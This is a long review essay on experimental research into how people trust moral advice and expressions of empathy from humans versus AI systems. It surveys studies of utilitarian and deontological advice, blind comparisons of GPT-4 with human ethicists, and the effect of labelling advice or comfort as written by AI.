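People may want different things from an official than from a partner in a game. In late 2020, Everett, Colombatto and Crockett led a study of 23,929 people in 22 countries, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021). Participants read about leaders who took sides in disputes over the Covid-19 pandemic. Some disputes were about whether to harm or restrict some people to benefit more people, for instance by giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Others were about whether a country should keep medicine for its own citizens or send it wherever it would do the most good.

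Leaders lost trust when they took the utilitarian side in the first kind of dispute, but gained trust when they took it in the second. The same was true when participants voted for someone to control a charitable donation, some of which that person could keep. So people dislike utilitarian reasoning when it means harming someone, but may welcome it in a leader when it means treating everyone's welfare as equally important. A parole board is supposed to be impartial too, so it might not lose trust by giving a stranger's safety the same weight as the shop assistant's.

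Agreement may matter much more than the 2016 experiments suggested. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) analysed 930 people's answers to variations on a single dilemma in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*. Gas is leaking into a hospital room with several patients, and a doctor can divert it to a room with one soldier. On a five-point scale, participants who favoured diverting the gas trusted others who favoured it about 1.2 points more than they trusted those who opposed it. Participants who opposed it trusted those who favoured it about 0.8 points less than they trusted fellow opponents. Most participants favoured diverting the gas, which is the utilitarian choice, so utilitarians were trusted more overall.

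Bostyn and colleagues also varied details of the dilemma, such as how many patients were at risk and whether the gas was deadly, but these changes had little or no effect. Their main experiment used only one basic dilemma, in which most people accepted the sacrifice, so it doesn't refute the earlier study. But when the researchers reanalysed a pilot study that included the footbridge dilemma, they found the same preference for like-minded people. A developer therefore can't assume that an AI will gain trust by always refusing to sacrifice anyone, because it may lose trust when most people think the sacrifice is right.

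### The same advice from a human and an AI

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) compared human and AI advisers in four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. They pre-registered each study, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

The 1,008 participants in Study 1 each considered two dilemmas. In one, killing someone was the means of saving others, as when a person hiding from soldiers could smother a crying baby to keep the group from being found. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone could redirect poisonous gas away from a room full of patients. Half the participants read advice from human experts and half from AI advisers. Each participant saw one adviser who recommended the sacrifice for the greater good and another who rejected it because killing is wrong.

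Participants trusted the human advisers more, even when the advice was the same. Study 2 repeated this result with another 1,030 people. The table gives standardised coefficients so that effects can be compared across questions. When planning the studies, the researchers treated 0.3 as a small to medium effect. The coefficients are a rough guide because the analyses also included combinations of adviser, advice and dilemma.

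| Effect of the adviser being human and not an AI | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Willingness to trust the adviser on other issues | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Blame for someone who follows the advice | −0.22 | −0.11 |

In Study 1, the advice also affected trust. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less when the death was a means and more when it was a side effect. Their own opinions explain much of this, since 70 per cent of them favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas but only 42 per cent did when the death was a means. After the researchers controlled for agreement with the advice, participants still trusted utilitarians slightly less in both kinds of dilemma, but the coefficient was only 0.09, compared with about 0.5 for agreement itself. This fits what Bostyn and colleagues found.

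Study 2 compared dilemmas about killing with dilemmas about helping. In one helping dilemma, a woman can spend a week building houses for people in need or stay with her lonely mother, who is housebound after an operation. The utilitarian adviser recommends building houses because it would bring more happiness to more people, while the other adviser says that we have special duties to those close to us. This second answer partly resembles care-based reasoning, because it mentions that her mother needs support now.

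Participants again trusted the non-utilitarian advisers more, with a coefficient of 0.42. In the helping dilemmas, this was because most participants agreed with the non-utilitarian advice: 67 per cent preferred to help the person who was closer and 22 per cent preferred the greater good. Once the researchers took agreement into account, they found no further distrust of utilitarians in the helping dilemmas and a small amount in the killing dilemmas.

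The pandemic leaders had gained trust by being impartial, so the adviser's role may matter. We might want a minister to treat all citizens equally and still think badly of a friend who tells us to leave our mother on her own. An AI might be in either role, advising a government or advising someone about their family.

### What people expect an AI to say

People seem to expect utilitarian advice from an AI more than from a human. Participants in Study 2 were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice and when a human gave utilitarian advice. The combined effect of adviser and type of advice was fairly large, with a coefficient of 0.65.

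People also seem to doubt that an AI will keep giving advice they like. Myers and Everett asked participants whether they expected to agree with the adviser about a different moral problem. Those who had agreed with a human tended to expect to agree again, but those who had agreed with an AI were less inclined to expect this. The effect was small in both studies, with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.19, but it is a problem for developers who hope to win trust by matching people's opinions.

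Myers and Everett then tested whether people distrust AI because they expect it to be erratic or because they expect it to apply one principle rigidly. In Study 3a, 189 people read advice from three advisers about the crying baby dilemma. At first, all three advisers opposed smothering the baby to save five people. One changed its answer when the number of people rose from five to a hundred. Another changed its answer when the killer would use a pillow instead of a hand, which shouldn't matter. The third never changed its answer. Participants rated how trustworthy the advisers were, and only then learned that at least one was an AI.

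People most trusted the adviser who always refused, and also thought it the most likely to be human. They thought the adviser who was swayed by the pillow was the most likely to be an AI. The researchers had predicted that people would most trust the adviser who responded to the larger number. But most participants believed that killing the baby was wrong even to save a hundred people, so they may not have thought the larger number was a good reason to change the advice.

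Study 3b gave 377 people a different dilemma, in which an armed man will blow up a building unless an employee kills a randomly chosen colleague. It also added an adviser who always recommended sacrificing the colleague. The irrelevant change was naming the employee Julie instead of James, and the relevant change was raising the number of people who would die from five to about a thousand. Participants again had the most trust in the adviser who always refused and the least in the one who was swayed by the employee's sex. They trusted the other two about equally. This time, 48.5 per cent chose the adviser who always recommended the sacrifice as the most likely to be an AI.

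Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisers more than those who change their advice, even for good reasons. Their results support this for the adviser who always refused the sacrifice, but participants did not reliably trust the adviser who always recommended it more than the one who considered the numbers. The results show more clearly that people dislike arbitrary changes and expect AI to be utilitarian. They don't show how people would respond to an AI that took circumstances into account if they knew it was an AI, because participants rated their trust before hearing that any adviser was one.

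### Robots and cars that choose the greater good

In some situations, people seem to want an AI to be utilitarian as well as expect it to be. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues described a runaway train that would kill four miners unless a repair worker, either a human or a robot, diverted it towards one miner. People expected the robot more than the human to divert the train, and blamed it more if it did nothing.

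In 2016 Malle and colleagues added pictures of the robot. People blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for diverting the train, the reverse of how they judged a human. They did not show this reversal when the robot looked humanoid. The humanoid robot may have seemed more capable of feeling, but its appearance could also have changed other beliefs about it, such as how much it understood.

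Young and Monroe (2019) studied a similar situation with a self-driving car, where the death would be a side effect. According to Myers and Everett's summary, people trusted utilitarian decision-makers more than non-utilitarian ones and humans more than AI, and the gap between humans and AI did not depend on the type of decision. This conflicts less than it seems to with Myers and Everett's own finding that people distrust utilitarian advice mainly when it involves using someone's death to save others. Diverting a train or swerving a car usually resembles flipping the switch, which most people accept.

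In 2021 Ryosuke Yokoi and Kazuya Nakayachi tested whether people trust a self-driving car more when it shares their moral beliefs. Sharing a participant's utilitarian belief strongly increased trust in the car. In two further experiments, they found no reliable evidence that sharing a deontological belief did so. It may still have an effect, but the results suggest that people may give a machine more credit for reasoning they expect from it than for reasoning they associate with humans.

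### Advisers built on fixed values

People in Myers and Everett's studies gave the most trust to an adviser that never changed its mind, but such an adviser might suit them badly. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) criticises a proposal that the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu adapted from Firth's ideal observer. Users would tell their artificial moral advisor which moral principles to follow. It would then work out what those principles require in each situation, free from emotion and human bias, and within basic limits set by moral experts.

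Liu and colleagues argue that no one has a stable set of principles to enter into an AI adviser. People learn to value some actions directly and judge others by their expected results, and the balance depends on factors such as experience, time and the complexity of the task. Someone's view of racial justice might also change after watching a video of George Floyd's murder, but the adviser would keep applying the old view until the user noticed the change and entered the new one. On this account, people are never free of bias and able to tell the adviser what they really value.

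Principles also conflict in ordinary life. A user who tells the adviser to avoid all violence will get bad advice when an armed man attacks someone. A rule against racial discrimination could conflict with the user's wish to support minority-owned businesses. Giubilini and Savulescu mostly treat inconsistency as a weakness that an adviser could help correct, whereas Liu and colleagues think people need to be able to change their priorities in new situations.

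A user's first statement of their principles shouldn't bind them for ever, but some changes in people's priorities are mistakes. A parole board that is harsher before lunch than after, for example, isn't responding to a new situation. An adviser could help by pointing out the difference and asking whether the board has a reason for it. For this to help, the board only needs to be able to recognise a bad reason, not to have a complete and permanent moral theory.

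Liu and colleagues set aside advisers that could follow people's changing priorities, because they thought such an adviser would amount to artificial general intelligence. Language models have since made part of this task easier, because users can describe a situation in their own words and correct the model as they talk. But a model that adapts to each user might just tell them what they want to hear. If the board is angry with a prisoner, the adviser needs to be able to tell whether the board has learned something about him or is only in a bad mood.

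### What current models do

People expect utilitarian reasoning from AI, but the language models that researchers have tested are often reluctant to endorse harm. In 2024 Giovanni Marraffini and colleagues gave 15 models a set of statements about utilitarian principles. Most models strongly favoured helping everyone impartially but rejected harming someone for the greater good. Standard utilitarianism supports both, and the models' views also differed from those of ordinary people. The models' combination of views is close to the one that increased trust in leaders during the pandemic.

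In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared language models with a representative sample of Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In dilemmas where a rule conflicted with better results, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of them were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could change when the researchers reworded the question. A model that says "no" to pushing the man may therefore be responding partly to the wording of the question rather than to a principle against killing. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

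The reasons a model gives can also depend on when it gives them. In 2025, Keenan Samway and colleagues classified models' reasoning in more than 600 trolley problems. The models tended to appeal to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. A user who saw only the later explanation might think the model was more utilitarian than its earlier reasoning suggested.

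Anita Keshmirian and colleagues found in 2025 that all six models they tested were more willing to accept directly harming one person to benefit others after discussing the case with other models. Groups of people show a similar tendency. If a parole board used several AI systems that consulted each other, it couldn't assume they would be as cautious together as each was alone.

All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may reason differently. The studies still give a reason to doubt that people's expectations about AI are accurate. But behaving better than expected doesn't necessarily make people more accepting of the models, because people may take an unexpected refusal to harm someone for a fluke.

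### Where a lack of feeling seems to cost most

People trust advisers least when the advisers recommend deliberately harming someone and the people judging them think that is wrong. This is true of human advisers too, so a belief that machines don't feel can't be the only cause. Finding out how much trust an AI loses by being a machine requires comparing it with a human who gives the same advice.

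People may favor a human adviser over an AI most strongly when both refuse to endorse harming someone. In Study 2, after Myers and Everett took agreement into account, endorsing a deliberate killing reduced trust in the human adviser more than in the AI, so the human's advantage was greater when both refused. They also rarely found a difference between human and AI advisers that gave utilitarian advice. This fits the results on robots and cars, where machines gained from choosing the greater good. The evidence is limited because the Study 2 result came from one of several analyses, and the corresponding difference in Study 1 was not quite statistically significant.

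A lack of feeling could explain this pattern. When a man refuses to smother a baby, we assume that the idea horrifies him and expect that horror to stop him next time. When an AI refuses, we may see only a rule that a programmer could change or that might not cover the next case, so the refusal is weaker evidence of what the AI will do in future. Care-based advice might also persuade us less when it comes from an AI, because we usually take such advice as a sign that the adviser cares.

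This is an inference, because Myers and Everett didn't ask participants how far they thought either adviser could feel. People might also trust humans more because they understand them better or can hold them responsible. Schenk varied whether an AI judge had empathy and found that students valued empathy more than consistency, but didn't compare kinds of moral reasoning. This finding suggests that a lack of feeling counts against an AI when it judges a person's conduct. It may matter less when an AI distributes medicine or ventilators, where people often want impartiality, but the pandemic study was about human leaders.

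None of these experiments varied both what people believed about an AI's feelings and how it reasoned. Malle's pictures of robots came closest, but they changed only how the robot looked. A better experiment would tell some people that an AI can feel and others that the same AI can't, and have it give utilitarian, deontological or care-based advice. If people distrust an unfeeling AI's refusal to harm someone because they think it feels no horror at the harm, believing that it can feel should increase their trust most when it refuses. If they mainly dislike that it weighs harms against benefits, giving non-utilitarian advice should increase their trust even when they are sure that it feels nothing.

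## How people judge the moral answers and the expressed empathy of language models

Most of the earlier experiments used only descriptions or recordings of machines. Language models let researchers show people real moral advice and expressions of sympathy, and people often like these better than the idea of a machine making moral decisions.

How people judge a language model's moral answers and expressed empathy depends on what researchers ask. Suppose an AI drafts a letter telling a shop assistant what a parole board decided. Researchers could ask her to rate the letter without telling her who wrote it, or after telling her that an AI did. They could also ask, before she reads anything, whether she would rather hear from a person. An AI can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

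### Moral answers from an unknown source

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 Americans ten pairs of short answers about whether an act was wrong and why. Half the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one answer in each pair, and the other was among the best from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course. The participants didn't know that a computer had written any of the answers, and only seven guessed.

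For each pair of answers, participants chose the better one on each of ten qualities or said they had no preference. On intelligence, GPT-4 won about three more of the ten comparisons than it lost. It won about two more on whether participants agreed with the answer, and about one more on how virtuous the writer seemed. On compassion, GPT-4 and the students tied.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Eighty per cent of participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original moral Turing test but passed the comparative version, since its answers had seemed no less moral than the students'. Aharoni and colleagues suggest participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they were too good. But the answers were also about a quarter longer than the students', and 70 per cent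 of participants mentioned length as a clue.

A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings of GPT-4's answers to their style. This is a serious worry because a fluent writer can make an ordinary moral point sound wise. The experiment can't separate the effects of style and content, since GPT-4's answers differed from the students' in both.

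Aharoni and colleagues also compare GPT-4 to psychopaths, who are said to "know the words but not the music", because it scored well on intelligence and rationality but not on compassion. The ratings don't really support this comparison. GPT-4 seemed as compassionate as the students, so its rating is no more a sign of psychopathy than theirs. The result shows only that people couldn't see any difference in compassion between the students, who could feel it, and GPT-4, which probably couldn't.

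In the first study in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 501 people rated explanations of moral judgements by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, above those of a representative sample of Americans. The second study compared a model with someone more expert than first-year students, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and saw no reliable difference in nuance.

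The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution because the column's questions are so difficult. If experts disagree about the right answer, a high rating may mean only that people found that answer more appealing. Some of the columns might also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

To avoid columns GPT-4 might have seen in training, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 that appeared after its release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's answers to imitate, to reduce the effect of style. People who saw both pieces of advice without knowing the source chose GPT-4's as more useful 57 per cent of the time. Members of the public chose it most often, at 60 per cent, while business students chose it 51 per cent of the time.

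The researchers also recruited academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, who preferred GPT-4's advice in 55 per cent of cases. Only eleven of them made these comparisons, so this figure could easily be due to chance. Still, it gives no sign that the experts detected flaws that the public had missed. When other participants rated one piece of advice at a time, the researchers found no reliable difference between GPT-4 and Appiah.

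A model can evidently write moral advice that people like even though, as far as anyone knows, it feels nothing, so feeling isn't necessary for people to accept the text itself. These studies don't show whether the advice was good, and the raters had nothing to lose if it was bad, because they were judging other people's problems.

### Advice that changes people's judgements

People can also rate advice highly without following it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether the model's advice changed people's minds. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times, in different words, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It gave arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others.

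The researchers then gave Americans either the footbridge dilemma or the version with a switch, along with one of ChatGPT's answers. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". Participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read an argument for it than if they had read one against it. In the footbridge dilemma, the advice changed which view the majority held.

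Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT made almost no difference to its influence. In the footbridge case, the label may have weakened that influence slightly, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could later correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. This ensured that the participants had noticed the label, but it may also have selected unusually attentive people.

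Eighty per cent of the participants said they would have reached the same judgement without any advice. But their judgements depended on which advice they had read, so they had apparently adopted ChatGPT's view without realising it.

Wolff found much the same in a doctoral dissertation that included twenty everyday dilemmas. Both altruistic and selfish advice affected people's decisions, and advice from an AI was as persuasive as advice from a human.

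People can be persuaded by an argument even when they doubt whoever is making it, which may reconcile these results with Myers and Everett's finding that people trust an AI less than a human who gives the same advice. A board member might say in a survey that she distrusts the narrative system and still vote as it recommends, because she can't forget its description of the woman watching the door. Trusting a system and following it are both forms of acceptance, and a belief that machines can't feel may reduce people's trust in a system more than their willingness to follow it.

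*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the footbridge dilemma to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man, while o1-mini, a model designed to reason at length before answering, recommended it 40 per cent of the time. A user who followed the advice could therefore reach a different moral conclusion after a software update. People might also rate o1-mini's advice lower than GPT-4o's, since many people distrust those who would push the man.

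The blind comparisons of moral answers used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and none included a model released after 2024. Newer models probably write at least as persuasively, but we can't tell from these studies whether people find their moral judgement better.

### What a label changes

Meincke and colleagues used all three measures in one experiment with 642 people. They assigned each person to one of three groups and gave everyone five dilemmas from The Ethicist. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. The second read both Appiah's and GPT-4's advice, labeled by author, and chose the more useful. The third did the same without labels.

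| What participants did | How often they favoured the AI |
|---|---|
| Chose an adviser before seeing any advice | 27.4% |
| Compared the advice with the sources labelled | 46.8% |
| Compared the advice with the sources hidden | 53.7% |

People who could read the advice showed far less resistance to the AI than people who couldn't. But part of this difference may come from the two groups answering different questions. Those who saw no advice said whom they wanted to hear from, while those who read it said which advice was more useful. Someone can find the AI's advice more useful and still want to hear from a person.

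The comparison between labelled and hidden sources doesn't have this problem, because both groups read the same words and answered the same question. The AI did about seven percentage points worse when the sources were labelled. People also rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale when they knew who had written each. Without labels, GPT-4's rating was slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

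In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Terwiesch asked, "How can a computer that has never been alive relate to the human struggle?" This doubt may not explain the resistance, since the study contains a hint that people turn to the human more for less emotional dilemmas. In four of the twenty dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after reading its advice, and these tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move beach equipment that someone had left unattended. Appiah had told these readers clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. Four dilemmas are too few to prove much, but they suggest that people sometimes prefer a human adviser because his advice is more definite.

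Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people consider an AI's arguments before telling them their source, though they acknowledge this raises ethical problems. This might work for a newspaper column, but it would be much riskier for a letter of sympathy, because the shop assistant might feel comforted by a person's concern and then find out no person had written to her.

### Empathy from a machine

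Research on comfort shows more directly how much people value having someone feel for them. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation they were facing and then gave them a reply. Either a human or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote the reply, and the researchers separately varied which of the two they named as its author. This let them separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

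People felt more heard when Bing Chat, rather than a person, had written the reply, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from Bing Chat. The AI was also better than the human writers at recognising their emotions. Other people rated its replies as more emotionally supportive, while the human writers offered more practical suggestions. Bing Chat was therefore good at cognitive empathy, or at least at imitating it.

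Matan Rubin and colleagues published nine experiments on this loss in 2025, with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. People who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference persisted when the researchers used other language models or changed the length of the replies and the delay before they arrived.

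The AI had written every reply, so the difference must have come from what people believed about the author rather than from better human writing. The label made more difference when a reply emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them than when it emphasised understanding them.

This is some of the best evidence that people value affective empathy and empathic concern for their own sake. An accurate description of someone's trouble can be useful whoever writes it, but "I feel for you" is a claim about the writer, and most people probably think it is false when it comes from a machine. We would expect the same pattern if Misselhorn is right that respect may require someone who really acknowledges our suffering.

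But we can't attribute the whole difference to people wanting someone to feel for them. Some people may dislike anything they know an AI has written, and in the study by Meincke and colleagues, an AI label made advice less appealing even when the advice didn't claim to share anyone's feelings. People may also value the time and effort a person puts into a reply. The shop assistant might value an official's letter because the official gave up part of his evening to write it, even if he felt little as he wrote. Rubin and colleagues compared kinds of empathy, which makes it less likely that a general dislike of AI explains everything they found. It is harder to separate how much people value a person's feeling from how much they value that person's attention.

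Rubin and colleagues also found that people who suspected an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply thought it less empathic. Their suspicion may have made the reply seem less empathic, or they may have become suspicious because the reply seemed hollow. Either way, attributing a reply to a person may not be enough to make it comforting if the reader doubts that the person wrote it.

People don't always rate replies labeled as AI below human ones. In 2025 Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht asked people to read replies to someone else's situation. The readers rated an AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which were which. They were judging sympathy for somebody else, so they may have been looking for a well-written reply. People who describe their own troubles may also want someone to care.

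An AI's words can also be good enough to outweigh the effect of labeling them as AI-written. If readers who didn't know the source would rate an AI's letter a full point above an official's, and the label lowers its rating by half a point, the AI's letter will still get the higher rating. Rubin and colleagues gave everyone AI-written replies, which removed any such advantage, so their results show the effect of the label but not whether an AI does better or worse than people overall.

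Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Inzlicht found that people usually chose to receive empathy from a human rather than an AI, although they rated the AI's empathy more highly. Rubin and colleagues also found that people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human. This needn't be a mistake, because people may want someone's company as well as the right words, and ratings of the words don't measure the company. For the same reason, people may visit a friend who consoles them clumsily rather than a stranger who would do it better.

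### Why an AI adviser seems moral

If people care so much whether a comforter has feelings, this might also affect whether they regard an AI as a moral adviser. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people, mostly university students in Malaysia. Participants imagined consulting chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude about personal dilemmas, such as abortion or a conflict between religion and their own wishes. They rated how humanlike, lively, likeable and intelligent the chatbots were, as well as their agency (acting on their own intentions and not just following a program) and their morality (being able to tell right from wrong).

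Students who saw more agency in the chatbots also tended to see them as more moral (standardised coefficient 0.28), as did those who rated them as more likeable (0.21) or more intelligent (0.20). Seeming humanlike or lively was associated with perceived morality only indirectly, because students who rated the chatbots highly on these qualities also tended to see more agency in them. The individual effects were small, and together the ratings accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in perceived morality.

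The connection with likeability is worrying because a pleasant manner isn't evidence that advice is sound. Training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate, and if these results hold more widely, the same training could make it seem more moral. But the survey can't show that likeability caused the higher ratings. A student who was fond of chatbots may have given them high marks for everything. The students didn't read any advice as part of the study, so they were rating their general impression of chatbots.

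Liew and colleagues left perceived experience out of their analysis because earlier research had found that people attribute very little of it to language models. The survey therefore can't show whether students would have seen the chatbots as more moral if they had thought the chatbots could feel. It does suggest that people can attribute some morality to a system for reasons other than a perceived ability to feel, such as its apparent intelligence.

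In *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, Oliveira, Brands and colleagues (2024) asked whether people think AI is worse at judging someone's morals than their abilities. Across three studies, 200 participants read short impressions of a person, each based on a single act, and estimated how likely it was that an AI had written each impression. The acts reflected either ability, such as solving a crossword, or character, such as shaving one's head when a partner needed cancer treatment. ChatGPT wrote all the impressions in the first two studies, and humans wrote all of them in the third.

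The researchers expected people to think AI less likely to have written the impressions about morality, reasoning that moral judgement seems to require emotion. The first and third studies supported this. In the second, by far the largest, the difference appeared only for favourable impressions. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the likelihood that an AI had written praise of someone's ability at 4.75 on average, and praise of someone's character at 3.96.

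The results were more consistent when the researchers asked directly how capable AI was of each kind of judgement. In the second study, participants rated AI 4.97 out of 7 for judging abilities and 4.22 for judging how moral someone's behaviour was, and the other studies found similar gaps. Participants may have rated AI lower on moral judgement because they thought it lacked feeling, and some mentioned missing emotion as a sign that an AI had written something. But Oliveira and colleagues didn't measure how much participants thought AI could feel. People might also think ability is easier to judge because the facts are clearer, such as whether someone finished the crossword.

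These beliefs date from the first half of 2023, when many participants had barely used a chatbot. Even so, they contrast strikingly with the blind ratings. Aharoni and colleagues' participants preferred GPT-4's moral answers to the students', but when later asked how willing they would be to consult an AI about a moral question, they averaged only 2.38 out of 5. The researchers had not told them which answers were GPT-4's, so they may not have realised how often they had preferred its moral reasoning.

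### From comfort to moral authority

People who value an AI's sympathy less may still accept its moral authority, because comfort and moral advice have different purposes. A sympathetic letter is supposed to make the shop assistant feel that somebody cares, so if nobody does, it has partly failed, however well it is worded. Advice about whether to report a breach of the contact ban can still be right if the adviser feels nothing. Believing that the adviser can't feel gives her a reason to doubt the advice only if she thinks feeling improves moral judgement.

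We might therefore expect an AI label to lower people's ratings of comforting messages more than their ratings of moral advice. The evidence can't confirm this, because the studies of comfort used different scales and situations from the study of The Ethicist. A test would have to give the same people both kinds of text, labeled in the same way, and none of the experiments described here did so.

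Exercising authority also differs from giving advice, because a prisoner can't ignore a parole decision the way a reader can ignore The Ethicist. Schenk's students wanted an AI judge to have empathy, but they read only a description of the judge, not a judgment it had written. The people who rated GPT-4's and GPT-4o's moral answers did read the models' own text, but those answers weren't binding on anyone. None of the studies covered here showed people a binding moral decision by a language model and varied whether they believed the model could feel.

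These studies also don't test whether people who feel comforted by a chatbot become more willing to accept its moral advice. Suppose the shop assistant spends several evenings telling a chatbot about the robbery and finds it kind. She might accept its opinion that she should forgive the man because she has come to trust it. Or she might welcome its sympathy but think its opinion on forgiveness worthless, since nobody has ever wronged it. Liew and colleagues' finding about likeability makes the first reaction plausible. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to follow people through real conversations and then see whose moral advice they took.
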